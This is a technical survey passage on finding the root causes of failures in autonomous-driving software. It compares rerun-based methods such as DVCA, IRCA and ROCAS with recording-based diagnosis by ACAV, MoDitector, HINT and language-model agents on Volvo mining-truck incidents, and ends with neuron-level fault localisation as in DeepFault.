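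The running times are more informative. Altered cases averaged 2.7 minutes for planning and between 15.1 and 20.3 minutes for the other modules, compared with half a day or more for a person. The developer ends up with one module and one message to examine. They can then use ordinary tools for ranking lines of code if the module is hand-written, but must still search the weights and training data if it is a network.

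### When two faults would each cause the crash

DVCA assumes a single faulty module. Suppose instead that the detector misses the pedestrian at the parked van because its training labels omitted half-hidden people, and that a bug in the control module also drops strong braking requests. Either fault alone would cause the car to hit her.

| Modules corrected | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
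| None | It plans no braking | Crash |
| Perception | It plans hard braking, but control drops the request | Crash |
| Control | It would obey a braking request, but planning makes none | Crash |
| Perception and control | It plans hard braking and carries it out | No crash |

DVCA first corrects both modules and the car stops, which rules out planning as the cause. It then corrects each module alone, and the car still crashes every time, so under a simple counterfactual test neither module would count as a cause. The published algorithm ends after this step without identifying a faulty module.

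If the second fault is instead in planning, such as a minimum clearance that is too small, the car still crashes when all the other modules are correct. DVCA therefore identifies planning as faulty and never examines the detector. A developer who repaired planning and repeated the analysis would then find the perception error. Further rounds can uncover more faults, provided each round identifies one.

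Two faults can also combine to cause a crash that neither would cause alone. If the detector reports the pedestrian half a second late and the planner drives too fast past parked vans, correcting either fault may prevent the crash. DVCA would then name only perception, because its first step tests the planner on perfect input. That answer is correct but omits the planner's fault, which may be easier to fix.

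### IRCA: searching a perception system for several causes

*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IRCA, a method for failures with more than one cause. It is used to find faults among the modules within perception, mainly in Autoware, another open-source driving platform. The largest Autoware configuration in the study has ten perception modules. Two are neural detectors, CenterPoint for lidar and YOLO for camera images. A hand-written module groups nearby lidar points into objects, and other modules filter, merge and track the results. A run counts as failed if the final list of objects is wrong, whether or not the car crashes.

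IRCA begins by comparing each module's output with the simulator's truth and recording the result as a fault-mode vector:

*V* = (missing obstacle, ghost obstacle, wrong class, wrong parameters)

Each entry is 1 if the module made that kind of error and 0 otherwise. "Wrong parameters" means an object's position, size or speed is off by more than a set threshold. A module that reports a truck as a car and puts it in the wrong place has the vector (0, 0, 1, 1), which the program stores as the binary number 0011, or 3.

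A non-zero vector shows that a module's output is wrong, but the cause may be an earlier module that supplied it with bad input. IRCA replaces outputs with the correct values and repeats the run, using the system's layout to limit the number of repeats. Where several branches merge, it first corrects the branch with the fewest modules. If the merged result becomes right, IRCA keeps that branch for closer study and discards the others. If the result stays wrong, IRCA discards the corrected branch and marks the merging module as a cause.

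This last inference assumes that a sound merging module always picks the correct input when it receives one, but a real merging module has no ground truth to check its inputs against. If two detectors report a clear road and a third, now corrected, reports a pedestrian, the module may be working as designed when it rejects the third report, but IRCA would still count it as faulty.

IRCA then searches along the remaining chain of modules. One of its test cases in Apollo 9.0 involved two causes: a camera detector missed a pedestrian, and the fusion module ignored what the detector reported. On a simplified chain of detector, position refinement, tracking and fusion, the search would go as follows:

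1. The pedestrian is missing from all four outputs, so all four modules are suspects.
2. IRCA corrects the first half of the chain, the detector and refinement. Tracking now includes the pedestrian, but the final output still lacks her. Tracking was wrong only because of its input, so IRCA clears it, and fusion must be a cause.
3. IRCA returns to the first half and judges it by its own output instead of the final one. Correcting the detector puts the pedestrian back into refinement's output, so the detector is a cause and refinement is not.

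IRCA can find two sufficient causes because it checks the first half separately. Correcting the detector alone doesn't change the final output, because fusion still drops the pedestrian. Replacing fusion's output with the truth puts her on the final list whatever the detector did, so a search that checked only the final output would identify fusion as the sole cause. But a developer who repaired only the fusion module would find her still missing. This kind of rerun shows only the effect of replacing a module's output, which can differ from the effect of repairing the module.

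Wang and colleagues tested on real faults by recreating seven groups of problems that users had reported to Autoware's developers, such as unrecognised buses and traffic cones. They also injected errors into module outputs, in twelve groups of 100 scenarios each. They compared IRCA with DVCA's search and two general methods for tracing software failures, AID and RCD. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent.

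| Method | Real faults | One injected error | Two injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 95.39 | 96.73 | 88.59 |
| AID | 74.99 | 94.21 | 63.56 |
| DVCA | 67.16 | 91.17 | 57.34 |
| RCD | 47.23 | 87.13 | 59.63 |

The methods differ little when one error is injected. With two errors, a method that stops at the first cause can reach at most 50% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. DVCA's recall was 43.00%. IRCA's recall was 97.50% for single errors and averaged 89.83% for two. The paper's introduction gives 89.83% as IRCA's recall on injected errors, but that figure covers two errors only.

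IRCA's score on real faults depends on a generous rule that gave it full credit for naming one complete explanation. Most of the problems had two or three possible explanations, because parallel branches had all missed the same object and correcting any one branch would have restored it. When IRCA had to name the modules in every explanation, its F1 fell to 78.32% with camera and lidar and 66.70% with lidar alone.

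The paper doesn't include a baseline that always gives the same answer, but its list of real faults is enough to calculate one. Always naming the point-grouping and shape-estimation modules would score an F1 of about 69% under the same rule, slightly more than DVCA but far less than IRCA.

Wang and colleagues set aside faults that cause a failure only in combination and report finding none in Autoware, though their own examples suggest there are some. In one, a truck went unrecognised because CenterPoint missed it and, on a separate branch, the point-grouping and shape modules misjudged its size. Either branch could have detected the truck on its own, so the failure required errors on both. IRCA returns only one branch in such cases, so a developer learns how to remove the failure but not everything that went wrong.

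These real problems are valuable because many involve learned components. A neural detector appears in at least one explanation for five of the seven real groups, while only one of the twelve injected groups involves a neural detector's output. For the real groups, the scores do not show how often IRCA chose the explanation with the detector, because the hand-written alternative earned the same credit.

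To fix the missed truck, developers raised a size limit in the shape module that had been too low, without changing the network. For missed traffic cones, they added specially made training data for the YOLO detector and changed the rules for merging its output with lidar data. IRCA could identify the detector as the source of such a fault, but people decided to change its training data. In the same investigation, IRCA led the researchers to a hand-written filter that was discarding correctly detected cones, and they submitted a fix.

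IRCA can also rule out all of perception as the cause of a failure. In one simulated drive, a car stopped at the foot of a ramp as if the slope were an obstacle, and it still stopped when perception's object list was corrected. The researchers then found that planning was reading unfiltered lidar points as well as the object list. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug.

In a small test on a real car, the perception system failed twice, missing a pedestrian standing close to a parked car and a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. A person on site supplied the ground truth, and correcting the modules that IRCA identified restored both objects to the system's output. This kind of rerun is easier for perception than for a whole car, because researchers can replay recorded sensor data without working out how a different steering decision would have changed it.

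### ROCAS: changing the scene, then the settings

DVCA and IRCA both need a correct output to replace a wrong one. *ROCAS* avoids this by comparing the crash with a similar drive without a crash. It reconstructs the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of all road users, then changes the surroundings but not the driving software. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions, searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident. It can adjust the position, speed or colour of other vehicles, the traffic lights or the weather, and it favours changes to objects close to the car and in front of it.

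The search identifies the object that triggered the accident and produces a safe drive for comparison. ROCAS then compares the messages of the two drives moment by moment. Its message difference ratio is 0 for identical messages and 1 for completely different ones. The ratio for a single value is 0 if it matches and 1 if it differs, and the ratio for a group of values is the average over its parts. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a path of four points, each with two coordinates and a time. If one coordinate differs, the ratio is 1/3 for that point, 1/12 for the path and 1/24 for the whole message.

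Two runs always differ a little, so ROCAS looks for a sudden jump in the ratio instead of comparing it with a fixed threshold. It treats the time of the jump in the control messages as the time of the accident and works backwards through the modules that feed control. It follows a link only if the earlier jump came no more than three seconds before the later one. The module with the earliest jump is the suspect.

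In the last stage, ROCAS restores the original scene and varies the suspect module's settings until the accident disappears. The car must also behave as before until shortly before the accident, since otherwise the search could avoid every collision by keeping the car parked. Limiting the search to one module cuts the number of settings by 85.8% on average. ROCAS took just over two hours in total, including about 1.7 hours for the settings search, whereas a search through all of Apollo's settings found nothing in 12 hours.

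The test set contained 144 simulated accidents in Apollo and LAV, a research system that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator. The accidents came from earlier studies that used automated testing to make the cars fail. The researchers sorted them into 12 types, three of which account for 116 of the 144 accidents. ROCAS found a setting for ten types, but none for collisions from the side or rear, or for collisions with kerbs and vegetation.

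The paper attributes these two types to missing features. The software had no way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side, and in the kerb collisions the car had no feasible route to its destination. Yet ROCAS had identified perception as the suspect module in both. One possible reason is that removing or moving an object for the comparison changes what perception correctly reports, so perception may be the first module whose output differs even if another module mishandled the object.

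Changing a setting can also prevent an accident even when the setting is not the fault. In one simulated crash, a truck skidded while turning on a wet road, and Apollo's car drove into it. ROCAS found that the car would stop if planning added a safety margin of 1.0 instead of 0.1. When the researchers read the code that used the margin, they found a different defect. The code assumed that the truck was pointing along its path, although the truck was sliding at an angle, so the car's estimate of the space the truck occupied was wrong. Using the truck's actual angle prevented the collision with the original margin. The researchers also warned that the larger margin could make the car stop unnecessarily elsewhere.

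### The red truck: threshold, network or data?

A similar problem arises in LAV, but there tracing the fault from the setting leads to a neural network. A simulated car stopped abruptly in a roundabout, where a following vehicle could have hit it. LAV has a braking network that uses images from a telephoto camera to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard. The car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. On an ordinary stretch of road the estimate is close to zero, but here it hovered around 0.2 because a red truck ahead shared some features with a red traffic light.

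When ROCAS removed the truck from the scene, the car drove on. It then identified perception as the suspect module and the threshold as the setting to change. Raising the threshold stopped the unwanted braking, but raising the speed limit had no effect. The paper's text gives the new threshold as 0.5, but its results table gives 0.2.

The case for blaming the threshold is that 0.2 is a low probability. If the network's numbers are accurate, a score of 0.2 means that one in five such scenes does call for braking. Whether to brake then depends on the cost of each mistake. Braking is the better choice when the probability exceeds

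*C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₘ)

where *C*ₛ is the cost of an unnecessary stop and *C*ₘ the cost of failing to brake when necessary. A threshold of 0.1 treats a missed red light as nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and a threshold of 0.5 treats them as equally bad. Many engineers would find 0.1 the more defensible choice, in which case the fault is that the network gave the truck so high a score.

Scores for real red lights would help to decide whether to change the threshold or correct the network. If the network gives every real red light at least 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 separates them from the truck, and changing the threshold is a sound repair. If it gives some distant or partly hidden red lights only 0.15, any threshold high enough to exclude the truck will also make the car run some red lights, so the network would need correcting. The paper's account of the case gives scores for the truck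 and for ordinary scenes, but not for real red lights.

Even a fault in the network could come from the training data. The training images may have contained few red trucks, or none in the part of the picture where traffic lights usually appear. A developer could test this by adding correctly labelled images of red trucks, retraining the network and repeating the drive. ROCAS cannot suggest this repair because it searches only settings, so its choice of the threshold is not evidence that the network and the data are free of faults.

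*ROCAS* checks for side effects by slightly altering the original scenarios to make 200 more. The car completed more drives with each new setting than with the old one. But small variations on a scene with a red truck mostly test whether the car still stops for the truck, and are a poor test of whether it still stops for red lights.

The risk is clearer in another LAV accident, in which the car stopped for a real red light that applied to a different road. An unusual junction had brought that light into view. ROCAS again identified the threshold as the cause and raised it from 0.1 to 0.9. By the formula above, the new threshold implies that an unnecessary stop is nine times as bad as a missed red light. The network may have correctly detected a red light in the image, but the system had no way of telling which light applied to the car, and changing the threshold cannot provide one.

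These two types, which cover seven accidents, are the only ones for which ROCAS traced a failure to perception and found a setting that prevented it. In both, the setting was a single number that controls how the car uses a network's output. The study therefore shows that a rerun can lead developers to the place where hand-written code uses a learned component's output, but it does not test whether the method can tell if the code or the component is at fault.

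### Driving systems without modules

All three methods require observing or replacing the outputs of separate modules. According to *ROCAS*, its method could identify the triggering object for an end-to-end network, but not a module or setting. Changing the scene still works because it needs no access to the software's internals. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies this approach to PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. The study removes one object at a time from scenes in CARLA and measures how much that object mattered by the change in driving.

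Removing objects one at a time has the same weakness as correcting modules one at a time. If two parked vans would each make the car stop, removing only one changes nothing. Testing every combination avoids this but soon requires many simulation runs, since ten objects have 1,024 subsets. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), which studies simulated cars driven by neural controllers, therefore measures methods by the number of runs they need and uses the exhaustive search as a baseline. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares methods with limits of 100 to 400 runs. Such searches can show which part of a scene a network reacted to, but the developer must still find out why.

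Every rerun also requires a simulation that reproduces the failure. For a crash on a real road, someone has to reconstruct the scene first, and a network that misread a real camera image may read the rendered version correctly. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, does not use tools such as ROCAS because they need a replayable scenario, and works only from the recording of the incident.

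## Diagnosis from a single recording

When a vehicle fails on a working site, driving the same route again may not reproduce the failure because, as Shaw and colleagues note, conditions outside the software also affect the outcome. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a case at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks, where developers instead have a short ticket and one recording of sensor signals, state changes and text logs. A few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data. The ticket's timestamp may be several minutes late because people often write the ticket after the truck has stopped.

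Working from a recording saves time in simulation too, where DVCA's reruns averaged 15 minutes or more for most modules. But developers can't correct an output in a recording and see whether the crash disappears, which is the test that made those reruns convincing. A recording shows only what happened and in what order, so any claim that one event caused another has to come from a rule or from someone's reasoning.

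### ACAV: trimming the recording and applying causal rules

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), a tool built for Apollo 7.0, first shortens the recording. It cuts the recording into 0.08-second frames and describes each by a few properties, such as whether the car is near a junction, which vehicles are close and what manoeuvre the planner has chosen. Consecutive frames with similar properties form a segment. ACAV discards a segment if more than 80% of its frames are uneventful, with no junction, crossing or stop sign and no vehicle that needs attention. On 110 simulated accidents, this removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones. Keeping only the last eight seconds would have removed 54% and kept 83%.

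ACAV then looks for frames that break rules taken from California's driver handbook and traffic law. Under one rule, for example, deciding to overtake at a junction or crossing is improper. For each suspicious frame, ACAV draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the car's planned path on the vertical axis. The plan appears as a curve, and another vehicle appears as a block covering the stretch of path it will occupy and the time it will be there. The plan is safe if its curve touches no block.

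ACAV draws the blocks twice, once from the prediction module's forecast and once from what the vehicle went on to do in later frames. The recording thus supplies its own answer key for prediction. ACAV compares the two versions and works through five possible events:

1. The car had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore: wrong priority prediction.
2. The plan avoids the forecast block but hits the real one: wrong trajectory prediction.
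3. The forecast was right, but a risky decision, such as overtaking, led the plan into a block: wrong behavioural planning.
4. The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed left too little room: wrong motion planning.
5. The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it: vehicle out of control, for example because it skidded.

In one recording, Apollo misjudged where one vehicle was heading and overtook another at a junction. By the time its prediction was correct, the car was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres to go, and it decided to yield too late.

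None of the five events is a perception error. The later frames come from the car's own messages, so they can correct a forecast only for an object that perception reported. If the detector never reported the pedestrian by the parked van, she would have no block in either version of the graph.

ACAV reported at least one event in 103 of the 110 accidents (93.6%). The other seven were minor scrapes. Sun and colleagues checked the reports by replaying the recordings, but nobody knew the true faults in advance, so this figure does not measure accuracy. "Out of control" appeared in all 103 because every accident happened in rain or snow, so it does not distinguish one accident from another. ACAV reported 264 events in total, between two and three per accident, and a developer still has to choose among them.

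To test ACAV on faults with known causes, the researchers changed Apollo's code in eight ways and collected 1,206 recordings. One change made the prediction module mark every vehicle as one to ignore, and another made the planner overtake anything nearby. ACAV correctly diagnosed 96.4% of the 281 prediction cases and 85.7% of the 925 planning cases. Always answering "planning" would name the right module in 76.7% of all the recordings, but ACAV also had to name the right kind of event.

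When ACAV finds several events, it treats one that lasts much longer than the others as the main cause. The rule suits the planted faults, which were present throughout each drive and so tended to produce long events. A forecast that is wrong for only half a second at the decisive moment could do just as much harm, but ACAV would rank a long skid above it.

The test also included no faults in learned components. One of the two prediction faults assigned unsuitable forecasting models to other vehicles, but the defect was in the code that chose the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the planted faults do not reflect real ones.

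### MoDitector: a separate oracle for each module

ACAV's reference answers cover only prediction. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define an oracle for each of four modules and use these oracles to generate crashes that a chosen module causes. They tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving platform, in the CARLA simulator. The method needs only one run of the crash, but two of the four oracles need the simulator's ground truth, so those two would not work on a recording from the road.

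| Module | What counts as an error | Needs ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The detected boxes overlap too little with the true ones | Yes |
| Prediction | The forecast strays from the path the object really took | Yes |
| Planning | The planned path hits the predicted path of a detected object | No |
| Control | The car's next position and speed differ from the plan | No |

Each oracle is meant to judge a module on the input that module received. If perception places a cyclist one metre too far left, the prediction oracle shifts the cyclist's true path one metre left before comparing it with the predicted path, so that it does not attribute perception's error to prediction.

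MoDitector attributes a crash to a module only if that module, and no other, makes an error in the last half second before the collision. To find such crashes, it repeatedly changes the weather and the movements of other road users, favouring scenarios in which the car comes close to a collision while one chosen module makes large errors and the others make small ones. In three-hour runs on four road layouts, it found an average of 216.7 single-module crashes, compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. It attributed 75.3 of them to prediction, 71.7 to planning, 55.3 to perception and 14.3 to control.

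The rule leaves many crashes unexplained. When Wang and colleagues ran two earlier testing tools on Pylot, 237 of the 363 crashes did not meet it, typically because several modules had made errors. Some of these crashes may still have had a single fault whose effects spread, but the rule cannot locate it.

To check the attributions, the researchers reran each crash with the chosen module's output corrected. This prevented 89.2% of the crashes attributed to perception, 89.3% of those attributed to prediction and all of those attributed to planning or control. The planning and control results are weak evidence, because the "correct" output for those modules was immediate braking, which can prevent a collision whichever module was at fault.

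The half-second window can also exclude the error that mattered. In ACAV's junction crash, the first error was a wrong forecast, which was corrected well before the impact. For the last 1.7 seconds, ACAV's report lists only a badly planned speed and some skidding. An oracle that checked only the final half second would probably have missed the prediction error.

The perception oracle has a further problem. Its error score is

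1 − (1/*N*) Σ [(*D* − *d*)/*D* × overlap]

where *N* is the number of detected objects, *D* the perception range, *d* each object's distance and overlap a number from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as an error. Suppose the detector draws a perfect box around the only object in view, at 60% of its range. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, so the formula as printed treats a perfect detection as an error. The sum also covers only detected objects, so a pedestrian whom the detector missed adds nothing to the score.

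### HINT: language models that test hypotheses

Oracles can show that several modules were wrong without showing which error led to the others. Zheng and colleagues' method, HINT, uses language models to infer this and then continues the search into the code.

HINT first arranges every module's messages on a timeline. It uses formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that must hold over time, to mark the interval in which the car broke a requirement. It also draws the scene from above, and a model that can read images describes the scene in writing. An agent (a language model that can call tools) then lists modules that may be at fault and runs a prepared check on the most promising one. The check tests whether the module's output follows from its input, whether later modules behaved consistently with that output, and whether the output makes sense on the map.

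The agent classifies each inconsistency as the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier error, a reaction that compensates for such an error, or a coincidence. In the overtaking bug described earlier, the false forecast is the source and the cautious plan is an effect.

In the second phase, HINT lists the tasks that the suspect module carried out during the failure, skipping code branches that the recording rules out. One agent reads only the design documents and states what each task should do, while another reads only the source code and states what each task does. Both fill in the same four fields: the task's goal, the conditions under which it acts, its safety constraints and its assumptions about the surroundings. Because the first agent never sees the code, a bug cannot influence its account of what the developers intended.

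The largest weighted mismatch among the four fields gives a value *V* between 0 and 1. HINT converts it into a suspiciousness score that depends on the quality of the evidence:

*S* = 1/*N* + (*V* − 1/*N*) × *R*₉ × *R*꜀

Here *N* is the number of candidate tasks, *R*₉ measures how well the documents support the stated intention, and *R*꜀ is the share of the relevant code that the agent managed to analyse. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9 and an *R*꜀ of 0.9, a well-documented task (*R*₉ = 0.8) scores 0.68. A poorly documented one (*R*₉ = 0.2) scores 0.24, which is below HINT's cut-off of 0.3, so HINT drops it. Lowering the score when documentation is weak prevents false alarms, but it also makes bugs in poorly documented code easier to miss.

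When the documents are vague, the first agent may infer a missing requirement, such as a stopping distance of at most 12.3 metres, from the failure itself. The "intended" behaviour is then partly a guess about what would have prevented this failure.

### How well HINT finds the fault

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on Apollo 9.0 with 63 injected faults and 9 real bugs. In each case, the current version of Apollo passed the scenario and the version with the defect failed it. Two developers confirmed from the logs that the defect caused the failure. Each failure occurred no more than five seconds after the faulty behaviour, so the test does not cover errors with slower effects.

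HINT identified the faulty module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to nearly 100%, which includes the 55.6% a developer would score by always answering "planning". HINT also outperformed ACAV and an oracle-based method modelled on MoDitector. The comparison with ACAV is uneven, because ACAV explains collisions and the test set also includes traffic violations and unfinished routes.

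HINT's main competitor for the whole search, from recording to code, was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same model as HINT's main agents. The researchers tested Claude Code alone and with HINT's prepared checks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the faulty class or function high enough.

| Faults | Method | Class ranked first | Class in top 5 | Function in top 10 |
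|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 injected | Claude Code | 25.4 | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| 63 injected | Claude Code with checks | 39.6 | 55.6 | 63.5 |
| 63 injected | HINT | 42.9 | 66.7 | 81.0 |
| 9 real | Claude Code | 33.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 9 real | Claude Code with checks | 33.3 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 9 real | HINT | 44.4 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

The prepared checks account for much of the gap between Claude Code and HINT on the injected faults. On the real bugs, HINT leads Claude Code by one bug in the first column and by two in each of the others.

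In a separate test, the researchers told every method which module was faulty. Claude Code then ranked the right class first for 57.2% of the injected faults, compared with 46.0% for HINT, but HINT placed the right function in the top ten more often, for 90.5% against 73.0%. AutoFL and LocAgent, two other language-model tools for searching code, scored 39.7% and 15.9%. On the real bugs, HINT placed the right function in the top ten for eight, LocAgent for four, Claude Code for three and AutoFL for two.

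Claude Code found more of the real bugs when it had to identify the module itself than when it was told the module. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because it received the failure record in the first test but only a description of the failure in the second. HINT's lead when every method knew the module may therefore be partly due to its having better evidence about the failure.

In an ablation on only the real bugs, the researchers removed one part of HINT at a time. Without the scene description, module accuracy fell from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the average diagnosis grew from 4 steps to more than 15. The full version of HINT placed the right function in the top ten for seven bugs. That number fell to two when a static map of the code replaced the list of tasks that had run, and to three when one model read the documents and the code together.

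These are large drops, but the full system's results also vary. It ranked the right class first for two bugs in the ablation, four in the full search and five when it was given the module. This three-bug spread is larger than any of HINT's leads over Claude Code in the full search.

None of the 72 cases is a perception fault. Zheng and colleagues say that adding some would require reproducible perception failures with reliable labels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly reports that few public datasets label sensor anomalies other than bad weather, and it offers a toolkit that adds 94 kinds of artificial symptom to camera, lidar and radar data. Such data could test whether a method can tell a faulty sensor from a faulty module, but not whether it can find a defect in a network's weights, because the toolkit changes only the sensor data. HINT could at best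 trace such a defect to the right module, because its second phase compares documents with source code, and neither describes what an individual weight should do.

### Agents on real incidents: Volvo's mining trucks

The Volvo study applied language-model agents to 12 solved incidents from the company's records. For each incident, the researchers restored the code to its state just before the fix and hid everything written later. In early experiments, a single agent tended to accept either the cause suggested in the ticket or the first plausible explanation.

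Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) documented the same weakness in cloud computing in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They ran six openly available models on 48,000 simulated diagnoses and catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure, including settling on one hypothesis too early and blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of the one that caused it. In a car, the second failure would mean blaming the planner for a bad forecast. On the easier of two systems, the best model named the right component first in 36% of cases, where random guessing would score 10%. These models are older and weaker than the one in the Volvo study, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages.

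Volvo's workflow tries to keep agents from fixating early on one cause by controlling what each one sees. One agent rewrites the ticket to contain only observed symptoms. If the reporter suggested a cause, only one analyst agent sees the suggestion, and it must look for evidence for and against it. Scripts then search the recording for anomalies, and another agent condenses the anomalies into a timeline. Up to four other analysts study this timeline separately. One builds a fault tree, which works back from the failure through the combinations of conditions that could produce it. Another traces the code, a third looks for alternative explanations, and a fourth checks recent software changes.

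Another agent merges matching hypotheses, and an assessor rates the resulting hypotheses on criteria such as how much they explain and whether they fit the timing. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts that reached each hypothesis. The table compares the workflow with a single agent that had the same model and tools. It shows in how many of the 12 incidents each one named a location that the real fix changed.

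| Location | Workflow, top three | Single agent, top three | Workflow, first | Single agent, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| File | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Function | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The median cost was $8.69 per incident for the workflow and $0.94 for the single agent. A lead of two incidents could be due to chance, as the study acknowledges.

Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers from the software team compared the workflow's top three hypotheses for each incident with the known fix. One accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in four, so a study with a single expert could have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%. In three incidents, the workflow identified a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another, where the fix had changed 17 files,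 both engineers accepted the explanation although no location matched.

An early anomaly can mislead a diagnosis. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop-off, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The speeding was real, but the fault was in the software's search for undrivable terrain, which ran only below a certain speed. The brief excess switched the search off, so the software did not detect the edge. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. In the workflow, an analyst that had not seen the theory found the true mechanism.

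The workflow ranked that correct hypothesis only third, partly because no other analyst had reached it. Agreement usually helped, since eight of the nine best accepted hypotheses came from two or more analysts. But all the analysts ran on the same model and started from the same timeline, so they could make the same mistake. Discarding the reporter's theory is also risky. In one incident, both engineers gave full marks to a hypothesis that only the analyst with access to the theory had produced.

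The study is small but valuable because it uses real faults. However, it provides little evidence about learned components, since the reference answer in every case was a code change.

### Errors that leave no anomaly

The Volvo workflow builds its timeline from anomalies, which are departures from expected behaviour. According to the study, a cause may be missing from the timeline if it produces no anomaly, for example when a value stays within its usual range. A missed pedestrian can be an error of this kind. The perception component outputs a clear road, prediction and planning respond correctly to that output, and none of their messages looks wrong before the impact.

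If the recording includes the raw camera and lidar data, developers can look for the pedestrian in the images and run the detector on them again. There may be no sign of her in a recording that has only the modules' messages. When a detector is merely late, later messages could help reveal the error. ACAV's use of later frames would extend naturally to perception, since a pedestrian who first appears in the messages at 10 metres was probably also there at 30.

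Recordings also contain harmless errors. Wang and colleagues added random noise to module outputs in 100 simulated drives that had gone well. Moving the points of each forecast path by up to half a metre made 17% of the drives fail, and moving them by up to a metre made 45% fail. Altering the detected boxes by up to 50% made only 19% fail. A recording of one drive cannot show whether a wrong output shortly before the crash was harmless.

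An end-to-end network provides even less evidence for diagnosis, because it has no messages between modules. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model video from six cameras and the path that such a network planned before a collision. The model identifies the cause as the foreground, the background or the weather, and reports its confidence. Its answer may suggest what kind of training scene to add, but it does not locate a fault in the network.

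*Bug2Scenario* (2026), which uses a language model to explain simulated failures, treats each explanation as only a candidate. It warns that a model without evidence from the recording may fit its explanation to the fault label it receives. The Volvo study proposes testing such candidates by turning each hypothesis into a simulated scenario and checking whether the result supports it. For the truck at the ramp, developers could simulate its approach twice with the same brief excess of speed, letting the terrain search switch off in one run and forcing it to stay on in the other. If the truck drove onto the ramp only in the first run, they would have causal evidence, which the recording alone could not provide, that the switch-off contributed to the failure.

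## Scoring neurons by their activity in passed and failed tests

A recording can at best lead developers to a module. If that module is a neural network, reading its source code will not help much, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the weights determine what the network does. Several research groups have therefore looked for faults inside networks using spectrum-based fault localisation, a debugging technique in which whatever is active mainly in failed tests is considered suspect.

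The technique suits image classifiers better than whole drives. Each labelled image can serve as a separate test with a known right answer, and different images activate different neurons (units that each combine their inputs using learned weights and output one number).

### Three formulas and why they disagree

Suppose a test set has *F* failed and *P* passed tests, and a line of code runs in *f* of the failed tests and *p* of the passed ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, took three formulas from research on ordinary software and applied them to neurons:

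Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

D∗ = *f*³ / (*p* + *F* − *f*)

The asterisk in D∗ stands for an exponent that the user chooses, here 3. The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical neurons in a network that failed 50 tests and passed 950.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests in which it was active | 40 | 10 |
| Passed tests in which it was active | 100 | 5 |
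| Tarantula | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Ochiai | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| D∗ | 582 | 22 |

Tarantula ranks B first because it compares how often a neuron was active in failed and passed tests. B was active 38 times as often in failed tests as in passed ones, and A only 7.6 times as often. The formula ignores the number of failed tests in which a neuron was active, so a neuron active in one failed test and no others would get a perfect score of 1. Ochiai ranks A first because it takes the geometric mean of recall and precision. A was active in 80% of the failed tests (recall), and 29% of the tests in which it was active failed (precision), compared with 20% and 67% for B. D∗ favours A even more strongly because it cubes the number of failed tests in which a neuron was active.

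Either ranking could be the useful one. If all 50 failures have the same cause, A is the better lead. If they have several causes, B may point to one of them, such as the dark clothing worn by ten of the missed pedestrians. A developer who does not yet know the cause cannot be sure which formula to use.

### DeepFault: from lines to neurons

Unlike a line of code, which either runs or does not, a neuron outputs a number for every image, so DeepFault counts it as active if its output exceeds a preset threshold. A neuron's score therefore depends partly on where the developer sets that threshold. DeepFault scores only the neurons in the hidden layers, between input and output. It treats the input neurons as correct because they only carry the pixel values, and leaves out the output neurons because they mostly add up the previous layer's outputs. It calculates the scores separately for each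 class of image and returns the *k* most suspicious neurons, breaking ties in favour of layers closer to the output.

Eniser and colleagues tested the method on six small image classifiers. Three recognised handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, with accuracies of 95% to 96.6%. The other three sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dog, bird and car, with accuracies of 70% to 76%. At 96.6% accuracy, the best digit network would misclassify about 340 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, or 34 per digit on average, so a few images could noticeably change a neuron's score.

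None of these networks had a known fault, so the researchers could not check whether DeepFault had named the right neurons. They tested instead whether exciting those neurons would cause new errors:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each suspicious neuron, calculate how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel.
3. Average these responses and change the pixels in the direction that raises the neurons' outputs, by no more than 10% of the pixel range.
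4. Classify the altered image.

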